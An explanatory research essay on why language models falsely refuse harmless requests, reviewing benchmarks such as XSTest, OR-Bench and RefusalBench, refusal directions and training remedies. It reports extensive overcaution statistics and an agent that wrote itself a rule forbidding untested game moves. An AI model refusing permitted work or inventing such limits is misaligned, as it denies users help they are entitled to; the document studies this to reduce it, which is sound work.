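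Lack of exploration may also contribute to false refusals, though these puzzles didn't involve refusals. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) links the two in models that reason before answering, and reports fewer false refusals after training that encouraged exploration. Developers can also show a model good answers to imitate, so that it doesn't have to find them by chance.

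The closest match to the hot stove effect comes from AI agents that learn from their own attempts, with no one to label what they avoid. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) describes an Opus 5 agent that played a game about combining gems. It had tried only one fusion, jade with opal, which produced worthless slag. By its fifth attempt, its prompt included an instruction never to try any second- or third-tier fusion, even untested ones. Its score had risen from 46 to 83 by the third attempt and stayed there for the next two. While the agent followed that instruction, it could not discover whether another fusion would work, but anyone who read the prompt could have deleted the line.

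## What sets off false refusals in language models?

The agent in the gem game avoided untested fusions because of a line in its prompt. Most refusals come instead from the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Nobody can find a rule for refusing just by reading those numbers, so researchers change the wording of requests to see which versions a model refuses, or measure its internal activity while it processes them.

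The simplest way to train refusal is to collect harmful requests, pair each with a refusal, and adjust the parameters to make that refusal a more probable reply. A model that saw only such pairs would learn to refuse nearly everything, so developers add harmless requests paired with helpful answers. Training then reduces the total

α × (error on harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (error on harmless requests),

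where the error on a request is larger when the model gives the intended reply a lower probability, and α sets how much the harmful requests count. Developers may also let the model write its own replies and reward it for refusing dangerous requests.

These pairs don't mark which part of a request makes it harmful. If conditioning is a good guide, refusal should become associated with whatever the harmful requests have in common and spread to harmless requests that resemble them. Guillaud (2026), in *De la difficulté à « faire dire non à l'IA »*, cites the journalist Arthur Holland Michel, who similarly writes that a chatbot will probably refuse any question statistically close to a forbidden one, such as how to poison a colleague.

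### Dangerous words or dangerous subjects?

XSTest was an early attempt to find out which resemblances to unsafe prompts trigger false refusals. Röttger and colleagues wrote 25 safe prompts for each of ten types, then made unsafe counterparts by changing as little as possible. The table shows how two 2023 models responded to six of the safe types. Llama 2 is the 70-billion-parameter version with its original system prompt. In a partial refusal, the model both objects and answers.

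| Type of safe prompt | Example | Llama 2, full refusals | Llama 2, partial refusals | GPT-4, full refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe setting | Building a weapon in Minecraft | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Safe target | Gutting a fish | 40% | 24% | 0% |
| Word with a second meaning | Buying a can of coke | 28% | 24% | 0% |
| Figure of speech | Making one's wife explode with laughter | 12% | 68% | 0% |
| Private facts about a fictional character | James Bond's social security number | 44% | 36% | 52% |
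| Similar facts about a public figure or body | Queen Elizabeth II's date of birth | 12% | 0% | 8% |

Lexical overfitting, the oversensitivity to individual words that Röttger and colleagues suspect causes false refusals, seems to be only part of the explanation. Llama 2 fully refused nearly all the prompts in which a dangerous word kept its dangerous meaning and only the setting made the request safe, such as those about weapons in Minecraft. It fully refused much less often when the word meant something else, as in prompts about cans of coke. If refusals depended only on single words, the two rates should have been similar. With figures of speech, the model usually rejected the literal meaning and then answered the intended question. The comparison is rough because each type had only 25 prompts and the words differed between types.

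GPT-4 had no trouble with double meanings, but it refused half the questions about fictional characters' private details. This suggests that the subject of personal information triggered its refusals more than any particular word did.

XSTest is now too easy to distinguish between leading models. Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists scores between 0.95 and 0.99 out of 1 for six 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A Stanford database with responses from 81 models marks XSTest as saturated. Röttger and colleagues, who created the test, warned that passing it does not prove a general strength, even though failing it reveals a weakness. Later results support this. On *RefusalBench*, a test of biology research prompts, nine models refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous requests, but they refused anywhere from 3% (Grok 4.20) to 91% (Kimi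 K2.6) of the harmless ones.

When a model rarely refuses harmless requests, the ones it does refuse tend to involve dangerous subjects. According to *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of the harmless requests in its developer's tests, mainly ones about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. Newer tests account for this pattern. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), for example, compares harmful and harmless requests about the same type of harm, so a model cannot do well by spotting the subject alone.

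### Harmless wording that came with harmful requests

A request for help with a crime also contains much that is harmless. For example, "help me make a video" is the harmless part of a request to make a video in which actors pose as satisfied customers. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* tests whether training teaches models to associate these harmless parts with refusal too.

The researchers used GPT-4o to remove the harm from the harmful requests in a training set while keeping everything else. Instructions for breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became instructions for opening the cabinet and retrieving the documents legally. GPT-4o then reworded each harmless request three times, moving further from the original each time. The researchers tested a Llama 3 model on all four versions before and after refusal training. Others had already modified this model to refuse very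 little. The training set combined harmful requests with ordinary harmless ones, and α was 0.2.

| Harmless version of a harmful training request | Refused before training | Refused after training |
|---|---|---|
| Harm removed, the rest kept | 3.6% | 71.4% |
| Reworded with the same content | 3.2% | 70.6% |
| Reworded, with one detail possibly dropped | 3.2% | 64.3% |
| Reworded, with any details dropped | 2.0% | 45.4% |

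This looks like a generalization gradient. Changing only the words barely changed the refusal rate, but removing details lowered it considerably. Training seems to have linked refusal to what the requests were about, including their harmless content, more than to particular words.

The researchers also compared internal activity in a Llama 2 model after similar training. The everyday questions it refused produced activity closer to that of the harmless versions than the everyday questions it answered did. This is a correlation, but it fits Shepard's point that generalization depends on distance in the learner's own space, regardless of how similar the wording is.

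Other results in the study fit the conditioning account less well. After training with about 22,000 ordinary instructions as its harmless examples, the Llama 3 model refused 57% of everyday questions and 96% of grade-school maths problems, even though maths problems don't resemble harmful requests. The model may have learned to answer requests that looked like its harmless training examples and to refuse most others. When the researchers used reinforcement learning instead, the model refused none of the maths problems but still refused 98% of a difficult set of prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound harmful. How far refusal spreads therefore depends on the training method as well as on what a request resembles.

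The choice of harmless examples also mattered. When the researchers replaced the 22,000 ordinary instructions with 248 harmless requests derived from the harmful ones, refusals fell to 21% of everyday questions and 1% of maths problems. When they used the looser rewordings as harmless examples, refusals of everyday questions rose back to 55–60%. A model learns most from a safe example that is close to a harmful one, just as the forager learns more from a safe 11 mm berry than from a safe 30 mm one.

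The improvement was limited, since the model had refused only 5% of everyday questions before any refusal training. It also now answered 8% of the harmful requests in one test, compared with 1.4% after training with the ordinary instructions.

### One request in several wordings

Rewording hardly changed the average refusal rate in that study, but the average can stay the same even when a model refuses one wording of a request and answers another. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, looked for such reversals. They took 2,000 prompts from existing tests of false refusal, generated five paraphrases of each, and kept those that passed automatic checks for similar meaning, different wording and harmlessness. This left about 10,000 prompts.

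For each refusal, the researchers found the five most similar prompts that the model answered. They then scored how differently the model processed the refused prompt and the answered ones, using its representations of the words, the probabilities it gave them and how predictable the text as a whole was to the model. They counted an average score of 0.75 or more as serious confusion.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Share of those refusals counted as confused |
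|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 50.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 40.9% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 8.2% | 29.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7% | 0.4% |

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused equally often, yet their confusion rates differ a hundredfold. Anonto and colleagues conclude that Qwen's refusals are far more consistent, but the cut-off of 0.75 exaggerates the contrast. Mistral's average score was 0.74, with most of its scores within 0.04 of that, while Qwen's average was 0.67. The cut-off therefore falls near the middle of Mistral's scores and above almost all of Qwen's.

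The score is also hard to interpret. It rises when a model processes two prompts more differently, which may happen because the prompts differ in meaning. The check for similar meaning was fairly loose, so some paraphrases may have changed the request. A simpler measure would be the share of requests that a model answers in one wording and refuses in another.

The study gives only weak evidence that risky-sounding words trigger refusals when the meaning stays the same. Among paraphrases that kept the meaning but changed most of the wording, Mistral refused 9.8% of those that automatic classifiers rated riskier (about 18 of 183) and 6.4% of those they rated safer (about 11 of 171). This difference could easily be due to chance.

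Röttger and colleagues also report inconsistent refusals. Without its system prompt, Llama 2 explained how to build a weapon in Minecraft but refused to explain how to beat a partner at checkers. The prompts differ in many ways, so this is not a controlled test, but few people would expect the checkers question to be the one it refused.

### How training on harmful requests spreads to harmless ones

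A language model processes a prompt through a series of layers, each transforming the output of the one before. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) compared the activity that harmful prompts and falsely refused ones produced in a Llama 2 model with 32 layers. The two kinds of prompt formed distinguishable groups in a plot of activity at layer 13, but the groups increasingly overlapped in deeper layers.

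The plots suggest that the model distinguishes the two kinds of prompt but uses that distinction poorly when choosing a reply. However, the plots show the activity in only a few dimensions, so groups that overlap there might still be separate in the full space.

Chen and colleagues also examined how the overlap could arise during training. Each training example has a gradient, the direction of change in the parameters that would increase the model's error on it fastest. Training moves the parameters the opposite way. Take a harmless prompt that resembles a harmful one, and let g(refuse) be its gradient when the intended reply is a refusal and g(help) its gradient when the intended reply is a helpful answer. Let h be the average gradient of a batch of harmful requests paired with refusals. The model's preference for refusing the harmless prompt is

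m = log P(refusal) − log P(helpful answer).

After a small training step of size η on the harmful requests alone, this preference changes by approximately

η × [g(refuse) · h − g(help) · h],

where the dots measure how far two gradients point the same way. If h overlaps more with g(refuse) than with g(help), each step makes the model more inclined to refuse a harmless prompt that was not even in the batch.

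Chen and colleagues found this imbalance in Llama 2. The gradients of different harmful requests also closely resembled one another, so their effects accumulated. One likely reason is that refusals repeat the same few phrases, whereas helpful answers differ from question to question. As in Spence's account of the pigeons, the model's reply depends on the balance between two tendencies that both spread, but here the updates that strengthen refusal are more concentrated. The derivation shows how false refusals can arise even when every label is correct, though Chen and colleagues do not claim that this is the only way they arise.

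Correct labels can still greatly reduce false refusals. One training set of 500 requests included 100 harmless prompts that sounded harmful, paired with helpful answers. Ordinary training on this set raised the share of difficult OR-Bench prompts that Llama 2 answered from 26% to 66%. On OKTest, a similar test that supplied no training examples, the share rose from 76% to 92%. The model's score for handling harmful requests safely stayed at 96% on one test and fell from 99.8% to 97.9% on another.

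With the paper's own method, which removes much of the overlap between the gradients and pushes the two groups of prompts apart, the model answered 77% of the OR-Bench prompts. Applying the method only to layers 12–22 worked as well as applying it to every layer, while applying it only to the last ten layers reached just 56%. This fits the idea that the useful distinction is present in the middle of the network. Training on correctly labelled counterexamples does not always reduce false refusals. In Gemma 7B, another model, ordinary training with the same counterexamples lowered the share of prompts answered from 62% to 58%, while the new method raised it to 70%.

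### Do correct and false refusals share the same machinery?

The activity at each layer of a language model is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found a single direction in this space that strongly influenced refusal. Weakening activity along this direction made models less likely to refuse harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse even harmless ones. This suggested that correct and false refusals depend on the same internal mechanism.

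In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied three models and found a different refusal direction for each of eleven sets of requests. The sets included harmful requests, questions too vague to answer, tasks beyond a model's abilities, and XSTest prompts that models had wrongly refused. The typical similarity between two sets' directions was between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones.

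Yet strengthening any of these directions had much the same effect on how often the models refused, with correct and false refusals rising together. The directions differed mainly in the kind of refusal they produced. Some led a model to stress that it was not human, and others led it to cite the law or the risk of harm. When Joad and colleagues broke the activity into simpler features, they found a core set of features that many kinds of refusal shared and a larger number specific to one or a few kinds.

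The overlap between the mechanisms behind false and correct refusals seems to vary between models. Suppressing the direction associated with false refusals also removed 74% of correct refusals in Qwen-7B-Chat, 33% in Llama 3 8B and 4% in Gemma 2 9B.

Even if correct and false refusals shared all their machinery at this stage, that would not make false refusals unavoidable. A smoke alarm sounds the same siren for burnt toast and a house fire, but a better sensor can still reduce its false alarms. Joad and colleagues cite work by Zhang and Sun (2026) that separates a direction for detecting harm from one for carrying out a refusal. If detection and refusal are distinct steps, a false refusal can start with a detection error, before the shared machinery is involved. Adjusting that machinery would then mostly shift the criterion for refusing, while better detection would raise sensitivity to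 the difference between harmful and harmless requests.

### How far does the comparison with conditioning go?

False refusals broadly fit the pattern expected from conditioning: a model trained to refuse harmful requests also refuses similar harmless ones, and safe examples that resemble the harmful requests limit this spread. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* finds that refusals become more likely as harmless requests get more similar to harmful ones, which is hard to explain if the model had simply learned what was wrong with each harmful request.

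The comparison does less to explain why the spread occurs. Shepard's forager avoids a second berry because it has no evidence that the berry is safe. Llama 2 had the evidence it needed to answer the Call of Duty question but refused anyway. In addition, Joad and colleagues cite a finding by Connor Kissane and others (2024) that language models already refuse many requests before they learn to act as assistants, so safety training may partly strengthen tendencies that came from ordinary text.

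Language models can also follow instructions. A sentence in a system prompt can immediately change what a model refuses, without new examples, whereas a pigeon has to learn from experience that 560 nm light brings no food. Anthropic reports that safety instructions in the system prompt of its Claude app improved how Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests. People can follow instructions and form rules too, as some did when Livesey and McLaren trained them on shades of green, so the experiments on people are a better comparison than those on pigeons.

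But a safety instruction can change a model's behaviour without making it consistent. When Röttger and colleagues gave Mistral 7B a safety prompt, it refused to justify discrimination against non-binary and Romani people but readily justified discrimination against trans and disabled people.

Developers also have far more control over what a model learns from than a bitten person has over the next dog they meet, because they can use labels and counterexamples. They can also supply reasons for refusing instead of stock apologies. Conditioning is therefore a better description of what careless refusal training tends to produce than of the limits of training. These tools work best when a harmless request differs from its harmful neighbour in some way the model can observe. It is easy to write a harmless counterpart to a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet, but much harder to write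 one for a question that is dangerous only when certain people ask it.

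## Do comparisons between models show a forced trade-off?

If catching more of the harmful requests always meant refusing more of the harmless ones, models with higher refusal rates on harmful requests should also have higher rates on harmless ones. Two research teams have compared models to look for this pattern, and one found it to be very strong while the other found almost no sign of it.

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models from eight families. A language model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful requests and rewrote each one into five that sounded harmful but were meant to be safe. Three other models then voted on which of these were safe. This gave 80,000 harmless prompts and about 600 harmful ones. The main comparison used about 1,000 harmless prompts that at least three leading models had refused.

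The researchers ranked the models by how many harmful prompts they refused, and again by how many harmless ones. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.89, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. For 20 of the models, the paper also gives refusal rates on all 80,000 harmless prompts. These produce about the same correlation, so the difficult prompts don't explain the result.

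In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) compared 21 open-weight models on their rates of false refusals and the share of harmful prompts they answered harmfully. Because the study counted harmful answers instead of refusals, a forced trade-off would produce a strong negative correlation. Al Hasan and Biswas found a correlation of −0.032 and concluded that the two errors are "effectively orthogonal", or unrelated. The table shows four of their models on the OR-Bench prompts.

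| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts given a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Qwen made fewer errors of both kinds than Llama, and Airavata made more of both. The two kinds of error therefore don't always trade off against each other, although comparing only Llama and DeepSeek would suggest that developers had to choose between them.

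### Why the two results differ

Airavata accounts for part of the difference. Without it, the published rates give a correlation of about −0.38. Cui and colleagues used ranks, which limit the influence of extreme values, and ranking Al Hasan and Biswas's models gives about −0.3 even with Airavata included. (Their table lists 22 models, so correlations calculated from it may differ slightly from theirs.) The sample is also small, and a measured correlation of −0.032 among 21 models is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41. The audit therefore rules out a trade-off as tight as the one in OR-Bench, but it doesn't show that the two errors are unrelated.

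The teams also defined a miss differently. Cui and colleagues counted any answer to a harmful prompt, while Al Hasan and Biswas counted an answer only if its content was harmful. Suppose someone asks why pregnant women should let their partners make decisions for them, and a model replies that they shouldn't have to. Cui and colleagues would probably count this reply as a miss, while Al Hasan and Biswas would count it as safe. Five models appear in both studies.

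| Model | Harmful prompts answered (Cui and colleagues) | Harmful answers (Al Hasan and Biswas) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.0% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0% | 0.5% |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 15.0% | 4.3% |

Deciding whether an answer is harmful is harder than deciding whether it is a refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models judge every response. The judges' estimates of false-refusal rates correlated at 0.990, but their estimates of harmful answers correlated at only 0.356. On one set of prompts, the first judge found harmful content in 0.11% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses and the second in 1.12%. Random errors in a measure weaken its correlation with other measures, so unreliable judging could hide a trade-off.

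One of the researchers also checked 50 responses on which the judges disagreed, and reports agreeing with the first judge on 47 and the second on 41. Those numbers can't both be right, because the researcher could agree with at most one judge on each response, so the two counts should add up to no more than 50.

The choice of prompts affects the result even when the models and the judge stay the same. Al Hasan and Biswas also used ToxiGen, a collection of hateful and harmless statements about social groups. On these prompts, their published rates of false refusals and harmful answers have a correlation of about +0.7, whereas a trade-off would produce a negative correlation. Airavata, Jais and Teuken, three models built for particular regions, had the three highest rates of false refusals and three of the four highest rates of harmful answers. A model that understands the statements poorly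 can easily make both errors.

### What a correlation between models measures

Signal detection theory explains how the same two errors can rise together in one set of models and trade off in another. The formulas for sensitivity and criterion can be rearranged to give

z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(FA) = −d′/2 − c,

where H is the hit rate and FA the false-alarm rate. A lower criterion raises both rates, while a higher sensitivity raises the hit rate and lowers the false-alarm rate. If sensitivity and criterion vary independently from model to model, the correlation between z(H) and z(FA) is

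r = [Var(c) − Var(d′)/4] / [Var(c) + Var(d′)/4],

where Var is the variance, a measure of how widely the models differ.

The correlation would be 1 if all the models had the same sensitivity, −1 if they all had the same criterion, and zero if the standard deviation of d′ were exactly twice that of c. It therefore depends on which models the researchers chose, and no value of it would establish a general rule about language models. The formula is exact only for the transformed rates, but ranks and untransformed rates behave similarly.

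For the 32 models in OR-Bench, the published rates on the difficult prompts give standard deviations of about 1.0 for the criterion and 0.6 for sensitivity. With these values, the formula predicts a correlation of about 0.84, close to the 0.89 that Cui and colleagues found. The models differed mostly in how readily they refused. This result describes the models available in 2023 and 2024 and doesn't show that a more sensitive model was impossible.

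Some of the 32 models were already more sensitive than others. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and one version of GPT-4 Turbo each refused 12.7% of the difficult harmless prompts, but the first refused 62% of the harmful ones and the second 96.5%. These rates imply sensitivities of about 1.4 and 3.0. The comparison may overstate GPT-4 Turbo's sensitivity, since it was one of the three models that voted on which prompts were harmless. But an earlier version of GPT-4 that had no vote still had a sensitivity of about 2.6. Someone replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with either GPT-4 model could have caught far more harmful requests without more false refusals.

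### Moving the criterion of a single model

To see what happens within one model, researchers can keep the requests the same and change how readily the model refuses. Gupta and Tanwisuth did this with 72 system prompts from eight families. Each family gave the model a different priority:

- answering directly
- refusing unsafe requests
- asking about unclear requests
- relying on evidence
- obeying higher-ranking instructions
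- treating quoted text as information only
- offering safe partial help
- analysing harmful text without acting on it

Each family had three levels of clarity. Vague prompts only named the priority, such as "Be safety-first when responding." Explicit prompts also described when the priority applied, and the clearest prompts added instructions for doubtful cases. Each level had three wordings, and the researchers also tested each model with no system prompt.

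Ten of the 13 models received the full set of 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests. The table shows how much of the variation in sensitivity and criterion each factor explained across all 13 models. Each percentage leaves out the variation explained by the other two factors, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

| Factor | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Which model it was | 91% | 94% |
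| Family of system prompt | 8% | 29% |
| Clarity of system prompt | 1% (not statistically significant) | 19% |

The models differed greatly on both measures, while system prompts mainly moved the criterion. Switching to a better model may therefore reduce both kinds of error, but rewriting the system prompt usually won't.

Average sensitivity ranged from 0.98 for a DeepSeek model to 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the top of that range is unreliable. To save money, Gupta and Tanwisuth tested Gemini and the other two leading commercial models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on only 28 to 30 requests, all from XSTest. They also compared all 13 models on the same 28 requests, of which only 8 were harmful, so a model that consistently answered just one harmful request would have a hit rate of 87.5%. System prompts still affected the criterion more than sensitivity in this comparison, but the sensitivity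 estimates changed.

The scoring may also have underestimated some models. It counted only plain refusals as hits, so a model got no credit for declining a harmful request and suggesting a safe alternative. This may be why average sensitivity was slightly lower under prompts that encouraged clarifying questions (2.28) than under prompts that encouraged answering (2.46). The automatic labels were unreliable for safe alternatives. A human rater agreed with 72 of 105 labels overall, but with only 5 of the 27 labels for responses the rater considered safe help.

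Cui and colleagues also added a system prompt that asked models to be both helpful and safe. All four models they tested refused more of both the harmful prompts and the difficult harmless ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused about 35 percentage points more of the harmful prompts and 55 more of the harmless ones. By the usual formula, its sensitivity stayed at about 1.4, so the prompt seems to have moved only the criterion. Mistral Large refused about 20 points more of the harmful prompts and only 10 more of the harmless ones. Its sensitivity rose from about 1.9 to 2.3, much as Mistral 7B's did on XSTest. A system prompt can therefore sometimes help a model use its existing knowledge to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, although it usually doesn't.

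Joad and colleagues changed how readily models refused by strengthening the internal directions associated with refusal. For each direction, they increased the strength in steps and measured refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts at each step. They tested three models on 200 prompts each, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that the model refused half of each kind before any strengthening.

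As the strength increased, both rates rose, in most cases to nearly 100%. At the strengths chosen for the main comparison, the models responded correctly to between 47.5% and 53.5% of prompts, about as well as guessing would.

These curves show that pushing the models harder towards refusal did not help them identify the harmful prompts they had been missing. If it had, refusals of those prompts would have risen well before refusals of the harmless ones. The curves are not a good measure of how sensitive the models normally are, because the researchers had selected prompts on which each model began with no sensitivity.

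Strengthening combinations of simpler internal features gave similar results, with at most 56% of responses correct. One combination made a Llama model refuse 98% of the harmless prompts but only 59% of the harmful ones. Crude interventions can therefore make a model worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, as well as shift its criterion for refusing.

### Why the best observed models do not mark a limit

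Researchers often draw a frontier through the models that no other tested model beats on both errors. In Al Hasan and Biswas's full results on the OR-Bench prompts, only two models are on this frontier. Mistral-7B refused 0.04% of harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 13.8% of harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-32B refused 0.17% of harmless prompts and gave no harmful answers.

If they had not tested Qwen-2.5-32B, the frontier would have looked like this:

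| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.04% | 13.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.26% | 4.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.32% | 0% |

Qwen-2.5-32B does better than both of the last two models, with no harmful answers and fewer false refusals than either, so the apparent trade-off, in which each reduction in harmful answers requires more false refusals, does not hold across all the models. The frontier shows the best results developers have achieved so far, and testing another model can only improve it or leave it unchanged. Like a measured d′, it cannot show that nobody could do better.

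A frontier can also make models look better than they are. A model that gives no harmful answers to about 600 prompts could still have a true rate of harmful answers of up to about 0.5%. Choosing the best results from many models also favours those that did well on the test prompts by chance. And a model that does well on one set of prompts may do worse on another. For example, Qwen-2.5-32B refused 2.6% of the harmless ToxiGen prompts, about 15 times its rate on OR-Bench.

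### How the choice of prompts changes the measurement

The trade-off can disappear when prompts are easy. In Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, Qwen-2.5-72B made no errors of either kind on XSTest but refused 3.4% of harmless ToxiGen prompts.

Selecting difficult prompts creates the opposite problem, because it can make a model's sensitivity look too low. Claude 3 Opus refused 9% of OR-Bench's 80,000 harmless prompts but 91% of the difficult ones. With the same harmful prompts in both calculations, its sensitivity is about 3.4 on the full set and 0.7 on the difficult set. The lower figure is partly due to selection, because Cui and colleagues chose the difficult prompts using refusals from a group of models that included Claude 3 Opus. They acknowledge that the difficult set exaggerates false refusals and that the full set is closer to ordinary use.

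Some of the refusals may not have been false alarms. The three models that voted on OR-Bench's prompts agreed with one another on about 83% of them. Cui and colleagues also considered Claude 3 Opus as a judge but rejected it as too conservative, because it agreed with two of the others only 53% and 56% of the time. A reasonable person could also disagree with some of the labels. The paper lists a request for "misleading information about marginalized communities that I should be aware of" as an example of a harmless prompt, and a question about discreet ways to have sex in public as an example of a harmful one.

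Cui and colleagues estimate that about 1.8% of the prompts labelled harmless, or about 1,400 of the 80,000, are really harmful. The method for choosing difficult prompts would tend to pick these out. Suppose, using invented figures, that at least three of the leading models refused 90% of the mislabelled prompts and 4% of the truly harmless ones. The difficult set would then be drawn from about 1,300 mislabelled prompts and 3,100 harmless ones, so about 29% of it would really be harmful. A small labelling error in the full set can therefore become a large one in the difficult set.

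Mislabelling can also make it look as if there is a trade-off. A model that is better at recognizing harm will refuse more of the harmful prompts mislabelled as safe, and the test will count these correct refusals as false alarms.

A single score can also hide large differences between subjects. Llama 3.1 70B answered only 2% of OR-Bench's harmful prompts about self-harm but 68% of the sexual ones. Its overall score therefore depends on how many prompts of each kind the test contains.

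The same problem appears in biology, where both errors can matter a great deal. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models freely give high-risk information while others refuse benign scientific questions. *RefusalBench*, by Weidener and colleagues at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, measures these differences with requests to design or analyse proteins. It has 47 sets of three requests. Within each set the task stays the same, but the target changes from an ordinary human protein to one from a dangerous microbe, and then to a toxin or a protein from an even more tightly controlled organism. It also has 15 requests that openly aim to make something more harmful and have no legitimate purpose.

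The *RefusalBench* paper scores each model by subtracting its refusal rate for ordinary proteins from its rate for the most tightly controlled targets. The later online version subtracts it from the refusal rate for the 15 clearly dangerous requests instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 4% of the requests about ordinary proteins, 17% of those about the most tightly controlled targets and 96% of the clearly dangerous ones. It scores 0.13 by the first method, which would rank it tenth among the 22 models listed, and 0.92 by the second, which would rank it third. The right score depends on whether a model should refuse to design a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, as an antidote might.

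These scores also depend on the provider's filters and the wording of the system prompt. The Claude models' refusals of the clearly dangerous requests came from a filter run by the provider. Across four alternative wordings of the system prompt, refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Claude models tested, but by 27 to 87 points for the three models from other companies. The ranking of providers stayed the same, but testing with one system prompt gives only a rough idea of how often those other models refuse.

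A biology test is also easier if the harmful requests are obviously harmful. *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 46 fictional tasks that resemble real research but conceal a danger, along with 61 routine analyses adapted from published studies.

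## Has better training reduced both errors at once?

Comparing different models rarely shows what training could have achieved for any one of them, because they differ in so many ways. A more direct test is to train the same model in two ways and give both versions the same requests. If the second version makes fewer errors of one kind and no more of the other, the first was not on the best ROC curve achievable with the evidence it had.

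Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones, and different training would have lowered the second figure to 10% without changing the first. Then half of its false refusals were avoidable. This doesn't show that better training could remove the other half. A forager who learns to tell orange berries from yellow ones does better, but still can't tell which orange ones are poisonous.

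In a fair comparison, both versions have the same information, and researchers score them the same way on enough requests to rule out luck. In practice, one error often falls a lot while the other rises slightly. Researchers can then use the bell-curve model to estimate how many harmful requests the old version would have answered if they had only raised its criterion until it refused as few harmless requests as the new one. If the new version answers far fewer harmful requests than that, its sensitivity has improved.

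### Teaching the difference before teaching refusal

Early safety training seemed to reduce harmful answers at the expense of more false alarms. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's first LLaMA model on ordinary instructions plus up to 2,000 harmful ones paired with refusals. A few hundred refusals, about 3% of the training data, made the model much safer. With 2,000, it was overly cautious on more than half of 50 safe questions, such as how to kill weeds in a garden. The researchers suspected that the training data contained too few safe requests of that kind.

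Lu and colleagues repeated this recipe on newer models, with 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful ones, and found the same pattern. Partway through training, one small model gave refusal phrases a probability of about 10% even when asked to describe how a hurricane forms.

Their remedy was the extra training stage described earlier, which pushes apart the model's representations of toxic and merely toxic-looking prompts. It used 500 toxic prompts and 250 merely toxic-looking ones, and it changed only the layers up to roughly the middle of the network. Ordinary safety training followed. The table compares models trained with and without this stage. The sensitivities are estimates from the published rates.

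| Model | Safe responses to harmful prompts | Harmless OR-Bench prompts answered | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% → 81% | 72% → 83% | 1.2 → 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95% → 94% | 34% → 71% | 1.2 → 2.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 93% → 91% | 59% → 85% | 1.7 → 2.4 |

Only the smallest model improved on both measures. The others' losses of one and two points could be due to chance, since the tests contained 938 harmful prompts. The losses are also far smaller than a change of criterion would have caused. If Llama 3 had reached 85% just by refusing less readily, its share of safe responses should have fallen to about 75%.

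Adding the 250 toxic-looking prompts, paired with helpful answers, to the ordinary training data worked less well. It raised the share of OR-Bench prompts that Qwen2.5-7B answered from 34% to 53% without loss of safety, but made no difference to Llama 3 and slightly lowered the share for the smallest model. So Bianchi and colleagues seem to have been right that the data lacked such examples, but how a model learns from them also matters.

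The extra stage had other drawbacks. Llama 3's score on a set of science questions fell from 45% to 39%, and a language model acting as judge rated its replies better than those of the version without the extra stage only 46% of the time. A developer could therefore have a reason to skip the extra stage even if it reduced false refusals without increasing misses.

### The damage done by stock refusals

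Safety training usually teaches a model to open its refusals with a phrase like "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and then explain why. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested whether the opening phrase itself causes false refusals. They trained several models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful ones, and varied only the replies to the harmful ones. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct are sets of harmful requests.

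| Reply taught for harmful requests | AdvBench requests answered | MaliciousInstruct requests answered | Safe XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 2% | 2% | 39% |
| Stock refusal alone | 3% | 2% | 48% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 2% | 4% | 44% |
| One of 15 different refusals, then reasons | 2% | 2% | 55% |
| Reasons alone | 2% | 6% | 71% |
| Reasons that don't name the requested act | 3% | 2% | 66% |
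| Reasons that name the requested act | 4% | 5% | 80% |

Varying the wording of the refusal meets the strict test. False refusals fell from 61% to 45%, and the model answered no more of the harmful requests on either set. A developer could therefore have avoided some of the standard recipe's false refusals without collecting any new requests.

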